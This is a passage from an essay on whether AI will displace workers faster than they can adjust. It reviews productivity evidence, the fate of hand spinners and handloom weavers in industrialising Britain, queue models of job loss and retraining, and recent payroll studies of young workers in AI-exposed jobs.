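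Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. On that measure, labour productivity rose by only 0.2 per cent in a year. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude from evidence up to about June 2026 that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

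The sceptical reading fits the evidence better so far, but the figures are weak evidence of what more capable AI would do. Brynjolfsson helped organise the statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Less than two weeks earlier, his lab's tracker had shown no decisive sign of such a transformation. The two positions are compatible because the statement is about AI far more powerful than today's.

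### What would tell the two views apart

A few years of fast productivity growth would not settle whether AI makes the whole economy faster. US output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and then the boom ended. Acemoglu's estimate of the gain from AI amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, too small to distinguish from ordinary swings in the data. An extra two percentage points a year for five or six years, in line with the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, would be strong evidence against his estimate. Only productivity growth that kept rising every year, including in construction, care and manufacturing, would suggest explosive growth.

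The most direct test is whether machines are starting to produce more machines without people. The Stanford tracker measures the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital, after counting wages at every stage of the supply chain. If that share approached 100 per cent, human labour would no longer limit production. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly. Higher profits can also raise the share, so it would be useful to check it against the hours of human work needed to build a chip factory or a robot.

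How long firms take to make good use of each new generation of AI is also evidence about whether faster AI would speed up the economy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it will take years, however capable the AI is. The delay should shrink from one generation to the next if AI can take over whole jobs and manage its own introduction.

Financial markets may react before output does. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise. Real rates are high but still within their historical range. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from AI investment that investors expect long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year, with substantial risk. That rate is well above Moll and Imas's baseline and well below the fastest forecasts, though investors can be wrong.

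Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 8 per cent a year, which is nearly double their baseline and enough to double output per person in nine years.

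## What mechanisation did to workers in industrialising Britain

The fourth claim in the case for concern is that people and institutions adapt more slowly than the changes arrive. Optimists and pessimists about AI both draw on Britain's Industrial Revolution, when machines took over repetitive work on a large scale. Making cloth takes two main steps, spinning fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning from the 1770s and weaving mostly from the 1820s. In between, the spinning machines put hundreds of thousands of spinners out of work and made weavers unusually well off.

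### The end of hand spinning

Around 1770, spinning at a wheel was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, that it employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population. Nearly all were women, with some children. Women could fit spinning around other jobs and depended on it most in the months when farms had no work for them.

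Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, it took 2,000 hours with the best machine of 1780 and 300 with those of about 1795. Hand spinners could not compete, and factories took over cotton spinning first, then wool and flax. Workers smashed some of the machines in the 1770s, and a booklet of 1780 proposed taxing such machines, perhaps the first proposal for a tax on automation.

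Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compares what observers wrote about women's work at three dates. Arthur Young, a writer on agriculture, toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he had information about. Frederick Eden surveyed the condition of the poor in 1797 and found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a commission investigated the Poor Law, the system of parish relief for people who could not support themselves. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered its questions, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 14 per cent reported none, and 19 per cent reported seasonal work. Some of the parishes reporting seasonal work also said it was scarce. A number of parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

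The surveys covered different places, which could explain part of the contrast, so Schneider also looked at places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770 all had work for women, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work, and more than a fifth had seasonal work.

These percentages are shares of parishes, not of women, so they can't be converted into an unemployment rate. Few women had a single full-time job, and the end of spinning left many without work for part of the year rather than all of it. Population growth also put pressure on village work. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, puts it at 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, enough to add about three-quarters to the population. Villages would have needed many more jobs even if spinning had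 survived.

Still, most of the spinners had few obvious alternatives. By 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Some women must have found work in other trades, but the 1834 replies suggest that many still did not have enough to do. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier working paper on the same evidence, dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, which is longer than most working lives.

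Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that farm labourers' wages could not keep a family at its old standard of living once their wives stopped earning. These families ate potatoes and porridge instead of white bread and beef, and many people at the time blamed the labourers for having too many children. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning work may have helped push women out of paid work more generally, and notes that women's employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. Historians paid the spinners little attention, partly because they were women and children using simple equipment at home, as Schneider points out in *Stranded spinsters*.

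### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Cheap yarn still had to be woven, and in the 1780s people did that by hand. The number of cotton weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. According to Allen, one British man in ten was weaving cotton in the early nineteenth century, and at the height of the boom weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and some former spinners took it up.

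Older historians concluded that growing trade soon provided work for everyone the spinning machines displaced, and Acemoglu and Johnson largely follow them. Schneider's evidence conflicts with this view, partly because women in Lancashire could turn to weaving while those in wool-spinning villages elsewhere often could not. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett blamed the decay of one Cotswold village on machines that had taken away its spinning for the blanket makers of Witney. Cotton weaving also added only about 200,000 jobs in 40 years, so even if former spinners had taken all of them, more than two-thirds of the 700,000 would have had to find other work.

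The weavers' high earnings helped bring about the power loom, which ruined them. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful one in 1802. It passed the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. Such a slow machine could be profitable only because hand weaving had become so expensive. Allen calculates that if weavers' earnings relative to labourers' had stayed at their pre-boom level, a power loom would have needed to run twice as fast to compete. Inventors did not reach that speed until about 1820, and they might have given up without early sales. In Ireland, where wages were much lower, linen weavers kept using handlooms until after the famine of the 1840s, when labour became scarce.

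*Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026) found the same pattern in England during the Napoleonic Wars, when more than 10 per cent of men served in the armed forces. Places that lost more men to recruitment adopted more labour-saving machines. To rule out other explanations, such as industrial towns sending more recruits, the study uses differences in how easily warships could reach the coast, which affected naval recruitment but had no obvious connection with machinery. High pay is therefore poor protection against automation, because it makes replacing workers more profitable.

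Weavers' average wages fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while workers in cotton factories kept earning about 120 pence. In two Lancashire towns, a weaving family of six earned half as much in 1819 as in 1814. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a weaver's income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The witnesses had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted help from Parliament, but people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

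Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to the power loom. The dates in Allen's figures for the loom's spread fit this explanation less well than one might expect.

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
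| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Weavers' earnings in those two towns had halved before power looms wove more than a tenth of the cloth. A cheaper competitor can push down prices before it takes over a market, but other causes probably contributed. More people were entering weaving throughout these years, and many soldiers must have come home looking for work after the peace of 1815. Most plausibly, overcrowding in the trade and the end of the war started the fall, and the power loom made it permanent. By 1830 the average weaver earned 75 pence a week, less than a third of the 1806 wage.

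The weavers were also slow to leave the trade. There were still 188,000 of them in 1835, 15 years after their wages had collapsed. In the good years they were said to work four days a week, but in the 1830s they worked six, for 14 to 16 hours a day. Some preferred poverty to the factory, where, as the historian E. P. Thompson described, a weaving family could no longer work together, choose its own hours, or talk and sing at the loom. Weavers also had few other jobs to go to. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control.

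### Displacement, reinstatement and Ricardo's change of mind

Economists call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. The reinstatement effect is the creation of new tasks for people. Kishtainy gives the work of engineers, telephone operators and software designers as examples. Wages depend heavily on how fast new tasks appear compared with how fast machines take over old ones.

Spinning machines created a boom in weaving by raising demand for the next step in production, which people still did by hand. The boom is often described as a success for reinstatement, but weaving was an ancient trade rather than a new task. That kind of relief lasts only until somebody mechanises the next step too. When power looms arrived, cotton had no other large hand process to expand. Cheaper cloth did little for other trades, because clothing was a small part of household spending. Acemoglu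 and Johnson find few important new tasks before the railways of the 1830s, and do not think such tasks were widespread until after about 1850.

Wages could fall even while each worker produced more. Suppose ten hand weavers each make ten pieces of cloth a week. A mill then makes 100 pieces a week with two people minding power looms, so its output per worker is five times as high. If competition from the mill halves the payment for each piece, a hand weaver who still makes ten pieces earns half as much. The mill doesn't have to pay its two workers more either, as long as plenty of others want their jobs. The wage employers will pay depends on how much they gain from one more worker, and a machine can lower that gain while raising average output.

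David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, came round to a similar view late in life. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, a natural conclusion for someone who had watched the weaving boom. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his main work and said in it that his opinion had changed considerably. In a letter that year he wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would want to hire people.

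Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. From 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poverty. That August the authorities used force to break up a demonstration in Manchester of perhaps 60,000 people, whose demands for political reform owed much to the weavers' distress. Their explanation is an inference, since nobody has found a record of what persuaded him. But he had rejected much the same argument from another economist, John Barton, in 1817, which suggests that events moved him more than theory. The economic historian Joel Mokyr reads the chapter more mildly, as saying that higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for labour. Ricardo could have believed that and still thought the weavers were in trouble.

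### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that British workers in general, not only the spinners and weavers, gained little from early industrialisation. Between 1780 and 1840, average real wages rose by only 12 per cent, while output per worker rose by 46 per cent. Over the next 60 years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent against 90 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class described it just as it was ending.

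Allen's explanation is more about investment than about machines replacing people. The new technology needed mills, machines and steam engines, and each new urban job also needed housing and streets. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, which means that neither could easily replace the other. Better technology therefore raised output only as fast as people built the equipment it needed. Because capital was scarce, its owners took most of the gain, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent.

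Workers were too poor to save, so nearly all investment came out of profits and rents. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their income and took until the middle of the nineteenth century to build enough capital to match the technology. From then on, wages rose with output. Allen calibrated a mathematical model of this process to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the change in wages between those dates.

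If he is right, the pause was part of how Britain grew, because the high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. In his 2017 paper, he treats Acemoglu's theory of automation as an alternative explanation of the same stagnation. Investment solves a shortage of capital, but automation can hold wages down even when capital is plentiful, unless new tasks appear.

### How much of the pause is real

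Crafts disputes the figures. He found that Allen's method, applied correctly, shows output per worker rising by 39 per cent, not 46. The 12 per cent rise in wages comes from a series by the historian Charles Feinstein, and becomes 18 per cent with Allen's own index of living costs. Gregory Clark, and Jane Humphries with Jacob Weisdorf, have published much more optimistic wage series.

| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Rise |
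|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause in wage growth. Allen rejects them, and Crafts, though unsympathetic to the pessimists, sees no good reason to prefer either of the optimistic series. This leaves a gap between output and wages, but a smaller one than the best-known figures imply.

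Crafts makes a stronger objection to the idea that capitalists took the workers' share, finding that labour's share of national income hardly changed between 1770 and 1840. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. Wages rose by 27 per cent measured against the prices of what workers bought, but by 40 per cent measured against the prices of what Britain produced. If the price of cloth halves while a mill worker's pay and the price of bread stay the same, the worker can buy no more bread, but the pay is worth twice as much cloth, so a larger share of the mill's sales goes to wages. Something like this happened to Britain as a whole, because its exports became much cheaper. Profits did take a larger share of national income, at the expense of landowners' rents. Allen's own later estimates also show labour's share almost unchanged between 1798 and 1846, which makes this part of the original story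 hard to defend.

Another objection accepts that living standards stagnated but blames expensive food rather than machines. Bad harvests and the wars with France raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (May 2026) reports that real wages barely moved from 1790 to 1840. *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026), an account of the magazine's coverage, reports its argument that historians now attribute much of the hardship to food prices. The account offers the reassurance that new technology has repeatedly disrupted work without causing permanent mass unemployment.

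Food prices may well explain much of what happened to the average worker, but not the fall in weavers' pay, which dropped by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820 even before adjusting for prices. Factory workers in the same industry faced the same high food prices, and their real wages fell by about 10 per cent.

ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* adds war debt and slow productivity growth, which left little new output to share. The think tank's article is a polemic, and much of it attacks Marx and Engels, including opinions of theirs that have no bearing on what workers earned. Its economic points are reasonable, but they concern the average British worker, and average wages are a poor guide to displacement. They combine workers who lost with those who gained, and they leave out people without wages, so a woman who lost all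 her spinning work could disappear from the average. Counting her as earning nothing would have lowered it.

Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that quickly raises productivity at labour's expense. Before 1830, total factor productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13 per cent of workers. He also calls mechanisation devastating for some workers, including weavers and farm labourers. Threshing machines took away the labourers' winter earnings, and they rioted from 1830 to 1832.

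He is right that nobody should use the British wage series as a forecast for AI. A faster technology would produce more income from which to compensate the losers, a reason for optimism that Britain in 1820 lacked. But it could also reach many occupations at once, and then there might be no equivalent of the weaving boom to employ even some of the people it displaced.

### How long the adjustment took

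Most of the changes that improved workers' lives came late. The table counts years from 1769, when Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a spinning machine suited to factories.

| Change | Date | Years after 1769 |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament repeals its ban on trade unions | 1824 | 55 |
| Railway opens between Liverpool and Manchester | 1830 | 61 |
| Inspectors begin to enforce limits on child labour in textile mills | 1833 | 64 |
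| Average real wages start to keep up with output | about 1840 | about 70 |
| Ten-hour limit for women and teenagers in textile mills | 1847 | 78 |
| New kinds of work become widespread | after about 1850 | over 80 |
| Many working men in towns get the vote | 1867 | 98 |
| Unions gain secure legal status | 1871 | 102 |
| School becomes compulsory up to the age of ten in England and Wales | 1880 | 111 |
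| Nearly all men and most women over 30 get the vote | 1918 | 149 |

A weaver who was 25 in 1806, when the trade still paid well, was 52 when the factory inspectors started work and 66 when the ten-hour law passed. He would have had to live to 86 to vote under the reform of 1867. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, so workers displaced by machines had almost no say in how Parliament responded.

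Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared in the gains only once they had both new tasks and the power to bargain. The dates support this only in part. Wages began to rise with output around 1840, well before most working men could vote or unions had secure rights, so those reforms cannot have started the improvement. Schooling cannot have started it either, since Allen notes that literacy and school attendance rose little during the Industrial Revolution. Reform may have mattered more afterwards. Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.6 per cent a year, while output per worker grew by 1.0 per cent. But capital was also catching up with technology, and from the 1870s cheap American grain lowered the price of bread, so it is hard to say how much unions and votes raised pay. Their effect on hours, safety and child labour is much easier to see, because the law changed those directly.

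Some new work appeared before 1850, the date Acemoglu and Johnson give. Crafts cites estimates that the lower middle class grew from 9 per cent of families in 1798 to 15 per cent in 1846. The country gained from this, but a weaver of 50 or a village woman who had lived by spinning was unlikely to get a lower-middle-class job. A trade can also shrink without anyone in it finding better work, because the young stop joining and the old die. The number of handloom weavers fell fastest between 1835 and 1845, a generation after the good years ended.

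Britain became far richer, but many spinners and weavers lost their livelihoods and never recovered them. Whichever wage series is right, this refutes the common argument that workers need not fear a technology because it will eventually make society richer. We can't tell from the historical record how many people AI will displace or how quickly new work will appear, but the record does show how little acceleration is needed for lasting harm. The spinners lost their work while Britain's productivity was growing by less than half a per cent a year.

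## When job losses outrun the ability to adjust

The same number of job losses can do a little harm or a great deal, depending on how quickly they come. People who lose an occupation have to find another and often have to train for it first, and an economy has only so many vacancies and training places a year. If people lose jobs faster than they can find new ones, the number waiting for work or training grows.

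Suppose ten million workers must change occupation, and the economy can absorb one million of them a year. If the losses come evenly over ten years, no queue forms. If they come over two years, five million people a year need new work but only one million get it, so eight million are waiting after two years. The queue then takes eight more years to clear. Over the ten years, an average of four million people are waiting, which adds up to about 40 million lost worker-years.

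| Losses come over | Economy absorbs per year | Longest queue | Queue clears after | Worker-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million | none | no queue | 0 |
| 5 years | 1 million | 5 million | 10 years | 25 million |
| 2 years | 1 million | 8 million | 10 years | 40 million |
| 1 year | 1 million | 9 million | 10 years | 45 million |
| 2 years | 2 million | 6 million | 5 years | 15 million |

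In the first four rows, the last worker starts a new job at about the same time, in year ten. When job losses happen faster, people spend more of the years before then out of work instead of in their old jobs. Most of the damage comes from the first acceleration. Going from ten years to five adds 25 million lost worker-years, while going from two years to one adds only 5 million. Doubling the number of people the economy can absorb cuts the loss by more than half.

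### People who stop waiting

The example assumes that everyone waits for as long as it takes. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) built an economic model in which some people give up. His employer, the Inter-American Development Bank, published an earlier version of the paper in April 2026, and he revised it in November.

In the revised model, AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of all work, and firms have already automated a tenth of that share. AI adoption rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in 14.6 years on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. On both paths, the remaining automation displaces about 31 per cent of the workforce.

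When few displaced workers are in the queue to retrain and find a job, the average wait is about ten months. As the queue grows, the number who find jobs each year approaches a ceiling, which Levy Yeyati sets at 2.6 per cent of the workforce in his main scenario. By his formula, the average wait is about two years when 5 per cent of the workforce is in the queue, and nearly four years when 10 per cent is. Job losses peak at a rate equal to this ceiling on the slower path, and at more than three times that rate on the faster one.

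Displaced workers can also leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring early. Faster adoption gives them more reason to leave, because the wait for retraining is longer and those who complete it enter the same few occupations at the same time, which pushes down pay there. Levy Yeyati used a US survey of people who had lost their jobs to calibrate the model so that 8 per cent of displaced workers leave for good on the slower path. On the faster path, 26 per cent leave, although AI displaces the same number of people. As a share of the entire workforce, that is an increase from 2.5 to about 8 per cent. With half the retraining capacity, the share of displaced workers who leave rises from 24 to 45 per cent.

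Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that these outweigh the lost output only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 12 per cent. The threshold falls to 7.2 per cent if he values the free time of people who leave work at 58 per cent of the earnings they give up. He compares these thresholds with two scenarios based on OECD estimates, in which productivity rises by about 4 or 9 per cent. At the main level of capacity, the 9 per cent rise would justify faster adoption only if free time is counted, and the 4 per cent rise would not justify it either way. Both calculations add up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so faster adoption could pass the test even if displaced workers bore nearly all the losses and other people got the benefits.

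The numbers depend on a retraining capacity that Levy Yeyati assumes and nobody has measured. In the United States, 2.6 per cent of the workforce is more than four million people a year, while the main federal training programme trained about 37,000 dislocated workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people find new work without such a programme, so the real capacity must be far above 37,000, but it might also be far below four million. The result is also sensitive to how much work AI takes over. If the share is 25 per cent instead of 35, the productivity gain needed falls from 7.2 to 3.8 per cent. The model is good evidence that speed can do harm by itself, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much harm AI will do.

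### Why firms may automate too fast

A worker who loses a job when the queue is longest also makes everyone else in it wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker at that moment costs a total of 2.5 years of average earnings, with about half borne by the worker and the rest by others in the queue. If the firm waits five years to cut the job, the total falls to 1.2 years of earnings, partly because the queue is less crowded and partly because the calculation discounts later losses.

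Suppose a firm would gain one year's average earnings by automating a job now instead of in five years. Waiting would save workers 1.3 years' earnings, so society would be better off if the firm waited. But the firm doesn't bear the workers' loss, so it automates now. Like a driver who joins a traffic jam, the firm can impose a loss on others without being greedy or mistaken.

The April version, *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), drew a stronger conclusion. It found a single best speed of adoption, slower than the one firms would choose. Better institutions raise that speed, so a country that can retrain more people can automate faster. The November version compares particular speeds and doesn't claim that one is best. It also shows that the benefit of going slowly doesn't keep growing as retraining gets scarcer. When retraining capacity is very low, so many people give up even under slower adoption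 that speeding up adds less harm.

Retraining could speed up the automation it is meant to help people cope with, according to a working paper by Emadi, a specialist in operations management, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire*. This happens only if the technology is so far along that a small rise in labour costs speeds up its introduction, and too few people are left doing the work by hand. If either condition is missing, more retraining helps as intended. Similarly, high weavers' pay made the early power loom worth buying for British textile employers.

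### Whether the old escape routes are still open

A loom repeats the same few movements, and earlier computer programs followed rules written out in full, so both replaced repetitive work such as weaving plain cloth or adding up a payroll. People could move into work too varied to reduce to rules, including much of management, design, law and programming. Current AI can do parts of that work too. A payroll clerk who might once have retrained as a programmer may now find that employers need fewer new programmers.

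Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, an account of a public discussion, reports four questions that the economist Erik Hurst asks about any new technology: whether it helps workers or replaces them, whether their skills are useful elsewhere, what stands in the way of moving, and how fast the change comes. Farm workers displaced by tractors could move to factories, where the work was not too different. Factory workers had no similar industry to go to when manufacturing declined over the past 25 years, and about two million men left the workforce. Hurst thinks AI differs from earlier machines because it replaces mental labour, though he still expects it to hit jobs with well-defined, repeatable tasks hardest.

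How safe a job is from AI may now depend more on whether people have written down what it requires than on how repetitive it is. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A junior lawyer's work varies from day to day but relies heavily on codified knowledge. If AI is mainly good at codified knowledge, it threatens beginners most, because they have had little time to acquire tacit knowledge.

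US payroll data partly fit this idea. Jobs for young people have grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and jobs for experienced people have grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the slower growth for young people is no longer statistically significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may reflect a problem with graduate jobs in general.

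AI would still leave many jobs in nursing, building and repair, at least until robots improve, but not everyone could move into them easily. A school leaver can become an electrician much more easily than a 55-year-old accountant can.

### How long recovery has taken

The best-measured recent example of mass displacement is competition from Chinese imports, which grew rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared parts of the United States where many factories made similar goods with parts where few did. Their paper *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that the surge levelled off around 2010, but employment rates in the hardest-hit areas were still depressed in 2019. Few people had moved away, and many had stopped working.

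*Places versus People* (2025) found that the number of jobs in these areas had since recovered. But the recovery came mainly from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived and later found jobs in services such as health care and retail, so the areas did better than the workers who had lost their jobs there.

*Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* also deals with adjustment across generations. It examines technologies that increased demand for mental work in developed economies. Young people moved into such work in large numbers, but older people did not. The paper concludes, optimistically, that a new technology looks worse in its first few years than it will turn out to be, because each new generation is better prepared for it.

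That optimism depends on having enough time, and on young people knowing what to prepare for. On Levy Yeyati's faster path, a student could start a four-year degree when AI had reached 10 per cent of its eventual adoption and graduate when it had reached 86 per cent. AI may also reduce demand for the kind of work earlier generations studied for.

The trade comparison is imperfect because Chinese competition hit particular towns, where local shops also lost customers when factories closed. Office work is more spread out, so many places should avoid a collapse like those in factory towns, but displaced workers would have fewer unaffected places to move to.

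### Why the queue might never form

If AI spreads over decades, most occupations can shrink without many layoffs. In an occupation whose workers are spread evenly over a 40-year career, a fortieth of them retire each year. If employers stopped hiring, the occupation would halve in 20 years without anyone losing a job. Halving it in five years would mean dismissing three-eighths of the workforce. Even in the slower case, young people who had hoped to enter the occupation would have to find other work.

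Demand can also grow enough to make up for automation. Suppose AI lets one programmer do the work of two. If cheaper software leads customers to buy 50 per cent more of it, the number of programmers falls by a quarter. If customers buy three times as much, the number rises by half. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economics writer Noah Smith gives the example of radiologists. Their hiring and salaries rose because AI made them more useful, although Geoffrey Hinton had expected it to eliminate their jobs within a few years. This is a good reason to distrust predictions about particular jobs, but a weaker reason for confidence about the future, because AI that helps radiologists read scans could later read them alone.

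New kinds of work might appear too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that employment and real wages eventually grew strongly after information technology spread. In Britain, such gains took more than half a century to become common after the first spinning machines. AI might help people create new work sooner, but employers might then give some of that work to AI. There is little evidence yet on which effect is stronger.

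AI could also make retraining cheaper. AI tutors available at any hour would teach far more people at once than a college can, and in the invented example, doubling retraining capacity prevents the loss of 25 million worker-years. But teaching people does not create vacancies for them to fill. Levy Yeyati cites a 2013 study by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, which found that helping some people find work can push aside others who want the same jobs. AI tutors would therefore help much more if employers were short of trained people than if they were not hiring.

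### What the employment figures show

No large queue of displaced workers has formed so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll provider, for firms that employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

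Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent figure is a gap between more and less exposed jobs, not an unemployment rate, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2 per cent. Firms were hiring fewer young people but not dismissing more of them, since departures fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

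The first version of the study, from August 2025, drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which had begun to rise a few months before ChatGPT came out. That explanation now looks weak, because the gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it has kept widening since rates peaked.

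Education is a more serious problem for the study. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 percentage points. In another version of the sample, the remaining gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But graduates may also be suffering because AI does the kind of work they trained for, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

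The gap is also smaller in a large national government survey, where it was 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both, and differ most on education, health and public administration. Young people may also have found work at small new firms, and ADP's records include few of those.

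Even the meaning of "exposed" is uncertain. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI. They disagreed most about the jobs people consider most at risk, including telemarketers and tax preparers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives to their own measure and got similar results with each, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain their finding.

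Independent evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey up to August 2026. They reasoned that if AI was reducing jobs for graduates, the effect should appear that summer, when many were looking for their first job and AI use at work had become widespread. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing the result.

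*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a pattern in France closer to the American payroll data. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations that AI can easily do or assist with. Contract terminations have fallen too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, cites further studies that found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

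These findings are compatible, because a graduate who can't get a software job and works in a shop instead is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation but does not count as unemployed. There is fairly good evidence that hiring has fallen in some white-collar occupations, suggestive evidence that AI caused it, and little sign of mass unemployment. Employers seem to be adjusting by hiring less, which spares their existing staff at the expense of people who have not yet started their careers.

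### Whether to act before the losses appear

On 13 July 2026, a month before the revised payroll study came out, Brynjolfsson and three other researchers published "We Must Act Now". They compared AI with the Industrial Revolution cautiously, writing that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years and that this "could" bring a larger transformation "over a vastly shorter time frame". They named large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards complementing people.

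More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed at first, and the number was approaching 2,000 within days. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* lists Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and former policymakers such as Jason Furman and Gita Gopinath. It says support is so broad because the text is short and vague. The signatures show that many economists now take the possibility of a rapid transformation seriously, but not that they expect one. Daron Acemoglu signed even though he still doubts that AI will move so fast, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*.

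Anton Korinek, an organiser on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, made the argument about speed most directly. He said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Even in the case of steam, decades were not enough for many of Britain's spinners and weavers.

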